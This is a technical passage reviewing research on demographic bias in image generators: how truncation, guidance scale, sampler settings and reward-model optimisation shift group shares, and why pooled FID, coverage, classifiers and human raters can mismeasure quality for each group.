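Plain sampling roughly preserves the shares in the training data. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* with StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN adapted to small datasets. They trained generators on three sets of 12,000 FairFace portraits, with Black and white faces in ratios of 80 to 20, 50 to 50 and 20 to 80, and also examined a generator trained on FFHQ. Online workers judged the perceived race of the faces in samples of about 1,000 images. In all four cases, the share in the training data fell within the 95 per cent interval for the generated images, though samples of that size could still have missed a shift of one or two percentage points.

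The usual figures for FFHQ's composition come from the same workers, who judged that 69 per cent of a sample of 1,000 portraits showed white people, 4 per cent showed Black people and 27 per cent showed people who were neither.

The best evidence for diffusion models comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*. They trained models on celebrity faces and on fashion photographs without labels, prompts or guidance, then compared how often each attribute appeared in real and generated images. For clear-cut attributes such as spectacles or hats, the average shift was 0.71 percentage points on faces and 0.98 on fashion. For attributes that come in degrees, such as smiling or looking young, the shifts were 3.25 and 4.73 points. Much of this larger shift may come from the measurement, because a classifier has to divide a continuum at some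 threshold. Many faces lie close to that threshold, so a slight change in the images moves many of them across it.

BigGAN, a GAN from 2018, and a smaller diffusion model both shifted the attributes considerably more than the large diffusion model did, although BigGAN and the large model had similar quality scores. The averages are also a poor guide to the effect on rare groups. A drop of 0.7 percentage points is trivial for an attribute that 40 per cent of people have, but it would remove about a third of a group with a 2 per cent share.

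### Truncation

Truncation moves a StyleGAN code $w$, in the intermediate latent space W, towards the average code $\bar w$ before the generator draws the picture:

$$w' = \bar w + g\,(w - \bar w).$$

At a truncation level of $g = 1$ the pictures don't change, and at $g = 0$ they all show the same average face. Values in between give cleaner pictures because codes near the average resemble those the generator was trained on most often.

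Truncation shifts the codes of rare groups most because the average code depends on each group's share of the training data. Suppose the typical codes of groups A and B lie at 0 and 1 on a line through W. If group B supplies 4 per cent of the faces, the average code is at 0.04. Truncation at $g = 0.5$ then moves a typical group B code from 1 to $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.96 = 0.52$, about halfway to group A, while a typical group A code moves only from 0 to 0.02. Group B codes that started slightly closer to group A than usual end up on group A's side of the midpoint. With equal shares, the average code would be at 0.5, the typical codes would move to 0.25 and 0.75, and both groups would remain recognisable.

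Maluleke and colleagues observed this loss in the generator trained on FFHQ. Without truncation, 4 per cent of its faces were Black, as in the training data. At a truncation level of 0.5, none were, and the share of white faces had grown. When raters compared truncated with untruncated images, they picked the untruncated one as more likely to be fake in 58.7 per cent of comparisons, plus or minus about one percentage point. A developer who tuned the truncation level on such ratings would therefore have chosen the setting that removed Black faces. The change in racial makeup may explain some of the raters' preference, since they also tended to rank white faces above Black ones.

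Truncation reduces the share of whichever racial group is the minority in the training set, so it does not inherently favour white faces. Maluleke and colleagues generated 10,000 images at each of eleven truncation levels and sorted them with an automatic race classifier that was right about 84 per cent of the time. When the generator had been trained on 80 per cent Black faces, truncation increased the share of Black faces in the output.

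### Two groups under one prompt

Maluleke and colleagues left open whether classifier-free guidance, the equivalent setting for diffusion models, has the same effect. It has a related effect, but the groups' relative sizes alone don't determine which one loses out.

Written for the score, with $y$ for the prompt and $\gamma = 1 + \omega$ for the guidance scale, the guidance formula is

$$\hat s_t(x) = \gamma\, s_t(x \mid y) + (1-\gamma)\, s_t(x).$$

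At $\gamma = 1$ the unprompted prediction, $s_t(x)$, drops out and guidance is off. Higher values aim at the density

$$p(x \mid y)^{\gamma}\, p(x)^{1-\gamma} \;\propto\; p(x)\, p(y \mid x)^{\gamma},$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that an image $x$ fits the prompt. Raising this probability to a power widens the gap between pictures that fit the prompt well and pictures that fit it less well.

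Suppose for simplicity that all images of a group fit the prompt equally well. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the two groups' shares when the model has no prompt. Their shares under guidance, $\pi_A'$ and $\pi_B'$, then satisfy

$$\frac{\pi_B'}{\pi_A'} = \frac{\pi_B}{\pi_A}\left(\frac{p(y \mid B)}{p(y \mid A)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Three invented cases show how differently this can turn out:

| Group B's share with no prompt | With the prompt, $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 3$ |
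|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 20% | 30% | 42% | 56% |

In the first case, group B nearly vanishes because the prompt already makes it rarer than it is in the model's overall output. In the second, group B is as rare overall as it is under the prompt, so guidance does not change its share. In the third, guidance turns a minority into the majority. Truncation, by contrast, would have removed the 4 per cent group first.

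Real samplers do not follow this arithmetic exactly, and the drift is usually milder. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that guidance multiplies the densities of noisy images, which gives a different result from multiplying the densities of clean images first and then adding noise. Several groups have therefore studied the path an image takes through the denoising steps.

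Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, analysed a prompt that matches two groups of images, a common one (group A) and a rare one (group B). They modelled the unprompted images as a single round cloud that favours neither group, so their setting resembles the first case in the table. In the early steps there is too much noise to tell the groups apart, and guidance pulls every image towards their weighted average, magnified by the guidance scale. With group A at +1, group B at −1 and shares of 80 and 20 per cent, the average is 0.6, and at a scale of 3 the pull is towards 1.8, far to group A's side. When the groups separate in the middle steps, few images are still close enough to group B to end up there, even though the region that leads to group B has not shrunk.

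In the last steps, according to the same analysis, guidance draws images of each group closer together, so Group B loses diversity as well as share. In tests on large diffusion models, strong early guidance reduced the overall variety of the images and strong late guidance made their fine details more alike, as the analysis predicted. Jin and colleagues also found that varying the guidance scale over the steps improved both quality and diversity. They did not sort the images by groups of people.

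Pfrommer and colleagues found a closer parallel to truncation. In their exactly solvable model, guidance exaggerates the features of each kind of image and also concentrates the output around the picture produced by all-zero starting noise. Zero is the average of the noise, much as $\bar w$ is the average code in StyleGAN. To test the prediction, they gave FLUX-Klein-9B, a recent open model, prompts whose images split almost evenly between two variants, such as an animal facing left or right. All-zero noise sometimes gave distorted pictures, so they made the central picture from ordinary noise, removing the coarse patterns that determine the layout and leaving the fine ones at full strength. As the guidance scale rose, a growing share of the images showed the same variant as this picture. The other variant never quite disappeared, which fits a limit they derived on how far the output can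 concentrate.

Other sampler settings also affect bias. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept the trained models fixed and varied only the sampling settings. On digits whose background colours mostly matched the digit, low guidance scales produced a smaller share of matching pictures than the training data contained, and high scales produced a larger one. The number of denoising steps had a similar effect. When Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, drew "a portrait photo of a lawyer", the proportion of portraits that fitted the gender stereotype rose from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent as the number of steps increased. The quality score levelled off early, so the later steps added bias but hardly improved quality. Roos and colleagues suspect that numerical errors in short runs make some images depart from the common pattern. They did not measure the proportion of lawyers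 in the training data who fitted the stereotype, so their result cannot show whether the model amplified the bias in that data.

### StayFair

Developers who correct a model's group shares usually do so at one guidance scale, and users then move the slider. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split the total bias accordingly. If $Q^{\gamma}(a \mid y)$ is the share of group $a$ at scale $\gamma$, and $T(a \mid y)$ is the share that somebody has chosen as the target, then

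$$Q^{\gamma} - T = \underbrace{(Q^{\gamma} - Q^{\mathrm{ref}})}_{\text{guidance bias}} + \underbrace{(Q^{\mathrm{ref}} - T)}_{\text{model bias}},$$

where "ref" marks a reference scale, such as the one at which a developer corrected the model. Earlier corrections mostly address the second term.

The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which the first term should vanish. Let $f_t(x)$ be the guidance function, the sampler's estimate of how well a noisy image fits the prompt. In the density that guidance aims at, two groups stand in the ratio

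$$\frac{p^{\gamma}(a \mid y)}{p^{\gamma}(a' \mid y)} = \frac{p^{0}(a \mid y)}{p^{0}(a' \mid y)} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_t(x)^{\gamma} \mid a]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t(x)^{\gamma} \mid a']},$$

with $p^0$ for the density at scale zero. If $f_t$ has the same distribution in both groups at every noise level, the last fraction equals 1 whatever the scale, and the ratio between the groups never changes.

Guidance can change the groups' shares even when their images fit the prompt equally well on average. Suppose every image of group A fits the prompt with probability $f = 0.5$, while half of group B's images have $f = 0.2$ and the other half have $f = 0.8$, so both groups average 0.5. At a guidance scale of 3, the average of $f^3$ is 0.125 for group A and 0.26 for group B, so group B's share relative to group A's roughly doubles.

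The theorem concerns the target density of guidance, which differs from the density of the sampler's output. Kim and colleagues extend it to that output only for an idealised Gaussian case. For real models, the condition is a design rule that experiments have to justify.

A small experiment confirms that the guidance function sets the direction of the drift. Kim and colleagues trained a diffusion model on red and green digits, with a different proportion of red for each digit, and guided it with a separate classifier. When they swapped in a classifier trained on the opposite colour proportions, the same diffusion model drifted the opposite way. With classifier-free guidance, about two thirds of the drift happened between the two lowest guidance scales, so comparisons that start at a fairly high scale miss most of it.

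The same reasoning helps explain why newer image models exaggerate the majority in male-dominated jobs more than in female-dominated ones. On FLUX.2, raising the guidance scale strengthened the real-world majority in 96.2 per cent of prompts for jobs held mostly by men, but in only 39.6 per cent of prompts for jobs held mostly by women. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the unprompted prediction. Guidance added women above a balance point and men below it, and that point was about 63 per cent women on FLUX.2 and 61 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3. This suggests that both models produce more women than men when they have no prompt. An occupation that starts at 55 per cent women would then shift towards men, like group B in the first row of the table above. The models' tendency to produce women may come from an attempt to balance the training data, but neither developer has published enough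 to tell.

StayFair, the paper's correction, changes the unprompted half of the formula. Diffusion models normally compute it from an empty prompt $\varnothing$. StayFair moves the text encoder's vector for that prompt, $E(\varnothing)$, along a line between two opposing words:

$$E(\varnothing_y) = E(\varnothing) + \alpha(y)\,\frac{E(\text{“male”}) - E(\text{“female”})}{\|E(\text{“male”}) - E(\text{“female”})\|}.$$

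Guidance pushes images away from the unprompted prediction, so shifting that prediction towards men makes the guided images drift less towards men. The size of the shift, $\alpha(y)$, differs from prompt to prompt. StayFair finds it by generating images at the lowest and highest guidance scales and adjusting $\alpha(y)$ until each group's share of the images is roughly the same at both. Where guidance comes from a separate classifier, StayFair instead retrains the classifier so that its outputs are distributed similarly across groups.

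Kim and colleagues measured guidance bias as the difference between a group's highest and lowest share across the guidance scales they tested, averaged over prompts when there were several. The text-to-image tests covered 33 occupations at five guidance scales, with 100 images per setting, and were repeated with three random seeds.

| Test | Guidance bias, standard (points) | With StayFair (points) |
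|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces, "smiling", gender | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| Celebrity faces, "blond hair", gender | 39.2 | 12.4 |
| FLUX.2, occupations, gender | 15.9 | 8.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 corrected by editing its attention layers, gender | 13.2 | 7.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 corrected by fine-tuning, gender | 19.3 | 9.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, occupations, race | 20.2 | 16.0 |

The strongest evidence for the method comes from the two corrected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their developers had balanced the shares at a guidance scale of 7.5, but the shares became less balanced when the scale changed. Applying the older corrections across many scales worked less well than changing the guidance.

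A steady share can still be very unequal. At the worst scale for each occupation, FLUX.2's images were on average 44.3 points away from an even split between men and women. StayFair reduced this to 36.0 points, which changes the split from roughly 94/6 to 86/14. For race, the improvement was modest, and StayFair had to pick a suitable direction for each occupation. Searching for $\alpha$ also takes a lot of computation for a new prompt. A quicker version estimates $\alpha$ from ten images. On new prompts, it lowered Stable Diffusion 3's guidance bias from 9.9 to 8.6 points, while the full search lowered it to 7.8.

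On FLUX.2 and the other text-to-image models, StayFair hardly changed the average scores for quality and prompt consistency. These averages pool images of men and women, so the quality gap between the two groups could still have changed. One of the scores, PickScore, also comes from a family of scoring models with demographic biases.

### Reward models

A reward model is a network that scores images. It is usually trained on people's choices among two or more generated images. Developers treat its scores as a measure of quality when they compare generators, filter training images, pick the best of several outputs and tune a generator's weights.

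Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens to the people in a picture when a program raises its score. They used ReNO, a method that leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts the starting noise $\varepsilon$. Starting from some noise, the program repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases

$$K(\varepsilon) + \lambda\, R\big(G(\varepsilon, y),\, y\big),$$

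where $G$ is the generator, $R$ the reward model, $\lambda$ a weight and $K$ a term that regularises the noise. The generators were three fast models that need only one step per image: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

Magid and colleagues needed starting images that showed people of different groups but came from neutral prompts. They generated reference pictures with prompts such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor", and searched for starting noise that gave a similar picture from the prompt "A photo of a doctor". They then ran the optimisation and compared perceived race before and after. To measure perceived race, they matched each picture with average features of real portraits whose sitters had stated their own race.

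With ImageReward as the score, 76.1 per cent of the images that began with a non-white person ended with a white person. The figure was 89.2 per cent with HPS and 36.2 per cent with CLIP, which measures only how well text and image match. The great majority of images of white people stayed white. ImageReward also turned more than 39 per cent of women into men. PickScore raised the rate of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, even though these prompts named the subject's race and gender and described ordinary activities such as holding a phone.

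Magid and colleagues' results suggest that the reward caused the changes in race. The starting noise for an Asian doctor came from a deliberate search, so almost any disturbance might return the picture to the generator's default. But random drift would not depend on the reward's sign, and when they minimised the reward instead of maximising it, the non-white subjects mostly kept their race, and with HPS and ImageReward some other subjects became Black. The exact percentages are less certain, because CLIP's image encoder assigned the race labels and CLIP was one of the models under test.

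A second set of tests used no generator and instead scored existing pictures that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked white subjects highest on average and Asian subjects lowest. This held for both positive prompts and unflattering ones such as "dishonest", so the ranking cannot come from a link between white faces and pleasant words. Magid and colleagues suggest that this preference explains the changes of race, because each step towards a higher score moves the noise towards the part of the input space that produces white people. For occupations, the gap between men's and women's scores followed US employment figures, with men scoring higher in jobs held mostly by men. In that respect a reward model favours the common case, much as truncation does. The preference for white faces under every prompt looks more like a general bias than a reflection of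 frequency.

Some of that taste comes from the raters. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. The real faces should have been about equally realistic, but participants ranked the ones they found attractive higher. They did so even when the instructions asked about image quality, though the effect was weaker than when the instructions asked about taste. Four of the five preference models tested had learned the same bias. When the researchers edited portraits one attribute at a time, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any of the other 39 attributes did (0.68 for one version of HPS and 0.64 for PickScore). PickScore also correlated with apparent youth (0.56).

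Generators steered by such models drifted towards younger and more feminine faces, and sometimes failed to produce an unattractive face when prompted for one. In the study by Magid and colleagues, however, ImageReward turned women into men. The prompts may explain the difference, since they described people at work and many occupations carry a male stereotype. ImageReward was also the preference model least affected by attractiveness. The direction of the drift depends on the score and the prompt, so a developer cannot assume it in advance.

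Other methods tune the generator's weights instead of adjusting the noise of single images. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* reports that rewards built on CLIP encode perceived demographics, and that two standard tuning methods can amplify this bias and narrow the range of people who appear. Its remedy is to estimate the directions in the reward model's features that carry demographic information and remove them before computing the score.

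Selecting images by quality score could reduce a rare group's share even if the score is unbiased. Suppose that group B appears in 20 per cent of a generator's images, and that sparse training data has made those images slightly worse, by half a standard deviation on a fair quality score. If a developer keeps only the best tenth of all images, group B's share falls to about 9 per cent. The selected images look better on average, partly because fewer of them show the group that the generator draws less well. If the developer then trains the next model on them, group B's share of the training data will be less than half its share of the original output, and the quality gap is likely to widen. Scoring each image only against others of its own group would preserve group B's share, but somebody would first have to label the images by group.

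## Measuring quality group by group

Sorting images by group before scoring them takes work, but skipping this step can hide a large quality gap between groups. Scoring each group separately also creates problems.

### What a pooled score hides

Consider a single image feature whose values follow the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ in real photographs of both groups. A generator's images of group A, 96 per cent of its output, have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.9 on this feature. Its images of group B have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so they are off-centre and too alike. The one-feature form of FID then gives

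$$\mathrm{FID}_A = 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02, \qquad \mathrm{FID}_B = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.50.$$

Group B's score is 25 times worse. Pooled together, the generated images have a mean of 0.116 and a standard deviation of about 0.891, which gives

$$\mathrm{FID}_{\mathrm{pooled}} \approx 0.116^2 + 0.109^2 \approx 0.025.$$

If group B's images were as good as group A's, the pooled score would be 0.020. Group B's defect therefore adds only 0.005 to the score, and moving the mean of both groups from 0.1 to 0.124 would add about as much. A developer comparing two models by pooled FID cannot tell a slight flaw in everyone's images from a serious flaw in a small group's images.

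Some recent work on correcting text-to-image models measures differences in image quality between attributes such as male and female. *LightFair* (2025) includes a score for these differences, Bias-Q, and *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) adopts it. Both papers also report how closely each corrected picture resembles the uncorrected model's picture for the same prompt and noise. A correction scores lower on this second measure when it changes a badly drawn face, so the measure is a poor guide to whether the face improved.

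Bias-Q applies to prompts that don't specify the attribute, and *LightFair* generates 100 images per prompt. If 6 per cent of the images for a prompt show women, the measured quality of images of women for that prompt depends on six images.

### Small samples

A perfect generator does not get an FID of zero, because the mean and spread of a finite sample stray from their true values. With one feature of variance 1 and $n$ generated images, the error in the mean adds $1/n$ on average and the error in the spread adds about $1/(2n)$. With $d$ independent features, and a reference set large enough to have no error of its own, the total is roughly

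$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}] \approx \frac{d}{n} + \frac{d(d+1)}{4n}.$$

The approximation holds when $n$ is much larger than $d$. With 100 features, a perfect generator would score about 0.3 on group A's 9,600 images and nearly 7 on group B's 400. The problem is worse with the usual Inception-v3 features, because there are 2,048 of them. With 400 images, the estimated covariance matrix has zero variance in at least 1,649 directions, however varied the images are.

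Using the same number of images for every group removes most of this distortion. Some remains because the error also grows with a group's variance, so doubling the standard deviation of every feature quadruples the error. Splitting a group's real photographs at random into two halves and computing the FID between them gives a floor for that group, provided each half is as large as the samples in the main comparison. Another option is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity of images within each of two sets with the average similarity between the sets. Unlike FID, MMD has an estimator that is unbiased at any sample size, though small samples still make it noisy.

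Coverage has a related problem, because it depends on the ratio of generated to real images. For a perfect generator with $N_g$ generated and $N_r$ real images, and spheres that reach to the $k$-th nearest real neighbour, the expected value is about

$$1 - \left(\frac{N_r}{N_r+N_g}\right)^{k}.$$

An audit might generate 1,000 images of each group and compare them with 5,000 real photographs of group A and 200 of group B. With $k = 5$, a perfect generator would get a coverage of 0.60 for group A and almost 1.00 for group B. The audit would then show a gap that does not exist, and group A would appear worse off even though it has more real photographs.

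Sample size also affects diversity scores that need no reference images. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) shows that scores based on entropy, a measure of how evenly images spread over different kinds, rise with the number of images. A group with fewer images will therefore tend to look less diverse.

### Unequal reference sets

Reference sets of equal size can still differ in variety. If the real photographs of one group are all passport pictures, they lie close together in feature space, so the spheres used to measure precision are small. A realistic picture of the same people at a wedding would fall outside every sphere and be counted as unrealistic. If the other group's photographs are varied, its spheres are large, and a somewhat distorted face can land inside one and be counted as realistic. The group with the narrower reference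 set would then have lower precision even if the generator produced equally good images of both groups.

Differences in photographic quality can be just as misleading. For example, a sharpness feature might average 1.0 in group A's photographs and 0.6 in group B's, which came from older cameras. If a generator's images average 0.95 for both groups, this feature adds $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to group A's FID and $0.35^2 = 0.1225$ to group B's. Group B's penalty is 49 times larger even though its generated images are just as sharp, and the generator could eliminate that penalty by making them as blurry as the photographs.

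Collecting more real photographs of a rare group helps with variety. Yu, Betke and Bargal (2025), in *Data Bias Mitigation and Evaluation Framework for Diffusion-based Generative Face Models*, combine large sets of Black faces with standard procedures for evaluating fairness. An auditor would still have to compare the lighting, resolution and poses in these sets with those in the other groups' photographs.

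### Group labels from a classifier

In most audits, a classifier decides which group each generated image belongs to. Even a low error rate matters when one group is small. If there are 9,600 images of group A and 400 of group B, and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time for both, it labels 480 images of group A and 380 of group B as group B. More than half of the images scored as group B then show group A. In the one-feature example, this mislabelling would lower group B's measured FID from 0.50 to about 0.13.

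The distortion is greater if the classifier fails most often on badly drawn faces, because those images are then left out of the group whose score they should worsen. Yamani and Baslyman (2024) saw signs of this when they checked DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis program, on 570 pictures of people at work from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Thirty-eight of the pictures had no face, or one too poor for a person to assign a race, but DeepFace labelled 18 of these white. It also often confused Middle Eastern, Latino and Asian faces with one another or labelled them white.

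Naming the group in the prompt makes a classifier unnecessary, but the images may not show that group. If Jess Smith's two-armed portraits had all looked realistic, an audit that sorted images by prompt would have counted them as good pictures of an amputee. An audit therefore needs one figure for the fraction of images that fail to show the requested group and another for the quality of the rest.

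### Testing image encoders with the DQA score

Even with equal samples and correct labels, a comparison of quality between groups can be wrong if the image encoder responds differently to different groups. Equally blurred pictures of two people might end up at different distances from their references because the encoder handles one kind of face less reliably. *Assessing the Reliability of Image Quality Metrics and Mitigating Quality Bias in Generative Models* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score called DQA to detect this problem.

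Let $f$ be the encoder and $D$ a distance between two sets of features, such as FID or MMD. With $A$ and $B$ for the two groups and $I$ for all the images together, the score is

$$\mathrm{DQA} = \frac{\big|\,D(f(A_{\mathrm{gen}}), f(A_{\mathrm{ref}})) - D(f(B_{\mathrm{gen}}), f(B_{\mathrm{ref}}))\,\big|}{D(f(I_{\mathrm{gen}}), f(I_{\mathrm{ref}}))}.$$

Each group has its own reference set, and a DQA of zero means that both groups' generated images are equally far from their references. A high DQA can mean that the generator produces worse images of one group or that the encoder measures the groups unevenly. To separate these causes, Jung and colleagues made images whose quality should be the same in every group, so any difference would point to the encoder.

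They used a version of Stable Diffusion that redraws part of an existing image. The pictures show ten professions (flight attendant, nurse, secretary, teacher, veterinarian, engineer, pilot, firefighter, surgeon and builder) and people from four racial groups (Asian, Black, Indian and white). Besides a good baseline version, Jung and colleagues produced five versions with deliberately worse settings. They then checked the damage with four networks that score a picture without any reference. The results for one of them, MUSIQ, on which higher is better, were as follows:

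| Version | Change from the baseline | Average score | Difference between men's and women's drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None (40 steps, guidance scale 7.5) | 72.58 | – |
| Weak guidance | Guidance scale of 1 | 72.21 | 0.15 |
| Fewer steps | 20 steps | 70.81 | 0.50 |
| Strong noise | Noise strength of 0.9 instead of 0.7 | 70.01 | 0.48 |
| No refiner | No refinement in the last fifth of the steps | 70.21 | 0.10 |
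| Combination | All four changes | 70.13 | 0.59 |

All four networks scored every damaged version significantly lower than the baseline, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between men and women on any of them. Jung and colleagues conclude that the damage was equal for both groups.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because a test can miss a small but real difference. In the combined version, the scores fell by 2.45 points on average, and the drops for men and women differed by 0.59 points, about a quarter of the average drop. On WaDIQaM, another of the networks, the difference under weak guidance was almost two thirds of the average drop. The check also compared only men with women, so equal damage across racial groups remains an assumption. Human ratings would have been better evidence, but Jung and colleagues judged them infeasible for the full set.

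#### Which encoders and models were unreliable

CLIP's image encoder was less reliable than a ResNet-50 network trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. On maps of CLIP's features, poorly drawn pictures often landed in the cluster of the wrong gender, while well-drawn ones mostly landed in the right one. CLIP's encoder is therefore least reliable on the images that an audit most needs to measure. The illustrations show firefighters and nurses, so one plausible explanation is that the uniform becomes the strongest remaining clue to gender when the face is unclear.

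Jung and colleagues also tested two models that answer questions about pictures, BLIP and PaliGemma. They asked the models whether each image was real or fake and whether the person's limbs were distorted, then used the answer probabilities in place of the distances in the DQA formula. Across genders, PaliGemma's answers were fairly even on realism but uneven on limbs, and BLIP's were the reverse. Across races, the pattern was similar but the DQA values were much higher. An auditor who tried only one question could therefore accept a model that would have failed on a second.

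The last test used TOPIQ, a network that predicts a quality score directly. A version trained on general photographs had a low DQA, while a version trained on faces had a much higher one. The face version was trained on CGFIQA, a dataset that *DSL FIQA* (Chen, 2024) describes as designed to overcome imbalances in skin tone and gender. Balanced training data evidently did not guarantee even scores. However, this form of DQA divides the difference between two average scores by the overall average, so it depends on the range of scores a network produces. A network whose scores run from 0.2 to 0.8 can easily get a higher DQA than one whose scores run from 0.7 to 0.8, which could explain part of the difference between the two versions of TOPIQ.

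The distance-based DQA also needs careful reading, because it depends on each group's share of the images. In the one-feature example, the gap between the groups is 0.48. Dividing it by the pooled FID gives a DQA of about 19 when group B supplies 4 per cent of the images and about 3 when it supplies half, although neither group's images have changed. DQA also doesn't show which group is worse off, and a generator that draws everyone badly can have a low DQA. Distances of 10 and 11 with an overall distance of 10.5 give a DQA of 0.1, while distances of 1 and 1.5 with an overall distance of 1.25 give 0.4, even though the second generator is far better for both groups. DQA suits comparisons of encoders on a fixed set of images, but an audit of generators should also report the two groups' distances.

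The same paper uses DQA to steer a diffusion model during sampling and applies it to chest X-rays. Reward models are no safer than the encoders for measuring quality, since Magid and colleagues found that the models' scores vary with the race and gender of the person shown.

### Human judges

People can spot a malformed hand that a feature distance misses, but their preferences about faces also affect their judgments. To measure one such preference, Maluleke and colleagues paired real portraits of Black and white people from FairFace and asked online workers which of the two was more likely to be fake. Because both photographs were real, an unbiased panel would have split evenly. In 1,700 comparisons, the workers judged the white face to be more real 55.2 per cent of the time, plus or minus 2.3 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because only 59 people took part in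 the whole study and answers from the same person are likely to be similar.

Maluleke and colleagues offer several possible causes. The dataset's photographs of Black people may be worse, perhaps because of cameras or because good photographs are harder to collect. The workers may also have judged faces of their own race more favourably, but nobody recorded the workers' race.

This preference is large enough to explain one of the study's other findings. The workers preferred images from generators trained on more white faces, even though the FIDs of the three generators were almost identical at 5.60, 5.63 and 5.68. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the shares of white faces from two generators. If the generators are equally good and the workers favour white faces as they did among real photographs, the first generator should win a fraction

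$$0.5 + 0.052\,(w_1 - w_2)$$

of the comparisons. The other terms cancel because pairs of the same race split evenly. Taking the shares from the training data, which the generators roughly preserved, gives these predictions:

| Shares of white faces compared | Predicted preference for the first (per cent) | Observed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% against 20% | 53.1 | 53.9 ± 1.0 |
| 80% against 50% | 51.6 | 52.0 ± 1.0 |
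| 50% against 20% | 51.6 | 51.0 ± 1.0 |

All three predictions fall within the margins of error, so the overall preference is no evidence that training on more white faces produced a better generator. This reasoning does not apply to comparisons between faces of the same race, because a preference for one race cannot affect them.

Attributes other than race also sway raters. In the experiment by Mannering and colleagues, for example, raters preferred attractive faces. Real photographs help here too, if they resemble the generated faces in age, expression and styling.

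The choice of judges can also change the result. Yamani and Baslyman collected two kinds of human ratings for pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. One annotator from the Middle East rated each picture from 1 (extremely deformed) to 3 (photorealistic). In an online questionnaire, other people looked at sets of five pictures of their own group and counted how many they would use in a project. The annotator's ratings averaged 2.48 for pictures of South Asian people and 2.73 for pictures of Black people, while the questionnaire averages were 1.27 and 2.60.

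The two scales are not comparable, so the drop from 2.48 to 1.27 means little by itself. But the annotator placed the South Asian pictures near the realistic end of one scale, while the respondents would have used only a quarter of them. A person might also reject a realistic picture because it is stereotyped or useless for the project. Only three respondents were South Asian and three were Black, so the disagreement is a reason for caution but not a reliable measurement. On pictures of Middle Eastern people, which 44 respondents rated, the annotator's and the respondents' averages for the six occupations agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.80).

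Yamani and Baslyman recommend at least one annotator from each group. They relied on human ratings because the automated methods they tried were unreliable. A person detector gave high confidence scores even when the face was deformed, and the scores from a detector of AI-generated images did not track quality. A classifier trained on their quality ratings reached an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.39 across three quality levels. They judged that Stable Diffusion 2.1 met their standard for equal quality because the differences between groups fell within 0.15, a tolerance they chose themselves in the absence of any regulation.

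### Face-quality algorithms

Most programs that rate photographs of faces estimate how useful a photograph will be for face recognition rather than how good it looks, so they may not be a good substitute for human judges. For example, a sharp portrait in profile can look good but work poorly as a passport photo.

In *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment*, Babnik and Štruc (2022) tested eight quality measures on 20,000 real photographs of 800 people, balanced by sex and across four racial groups. They discarded the photographs with the lowest scores and recorded how much less often a recognition system failed to match two pictures of the same person. A measure works well for a group if discarding the group's low-scoring photographs prevents many of these failures.

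All three measures trained on quality labels worked best for white people and worst for Black or Asian people with each of the three recognition systems. Two other measures designed for face recognition also mostly worked best for white people. Three general image-quality measures did not all work best for the same group, and their largest difference between racial groups was about 15 per cent. Differences between men and women were smaller. The measures that best predicted recognition errors also tended to be the most biased towards white people, so Babnik and Štruc attribute much of the bias to the underlying recognition systems.

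The scores "favour" white people's photographs only in the sense that they are more informative about them. The experiment did not show that those photographs received higher scores. The difference is still a problem when auditing a generator, because a real defect in a Black or Asian face may leave the score unchanged.

*Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) compared the scores themselves across four datasets and found no substantial demographic differences for most measures. The exceptions were average brightness and dynamic range (the span between dark and light), which varied with skin tone. The two studies are compatible, because scores can be similar on average across groups but more informative for some groups than for others. The exceptions matter especially for image generators, because a score that rises with brightness could reward a model for lightening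 dark skin.

*Fairness measures for biometric quality assessment* (Dörsch, Schlett and colleagues, 2024) summarises tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In these tests, several algorithms that check for underexposure, overexposure or an open mouth gave different results for different demographic groups, as did some that check resolution or whether the eyes are open.

Dörsch and colleagues mainly study how to condense several groups' scores into one fairness figure, and their examples show how a large gap can disappear again at this last stage. One candidate subtracts the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality best known from income statistics, from 1. For $n$ groups with average quality scores $Q_i$ and an overall average $\bar Q$, the coefficient is

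$$\mathrm{GC} = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |Q_i - Q_j|}{2n^2\,\bar Q}.$$

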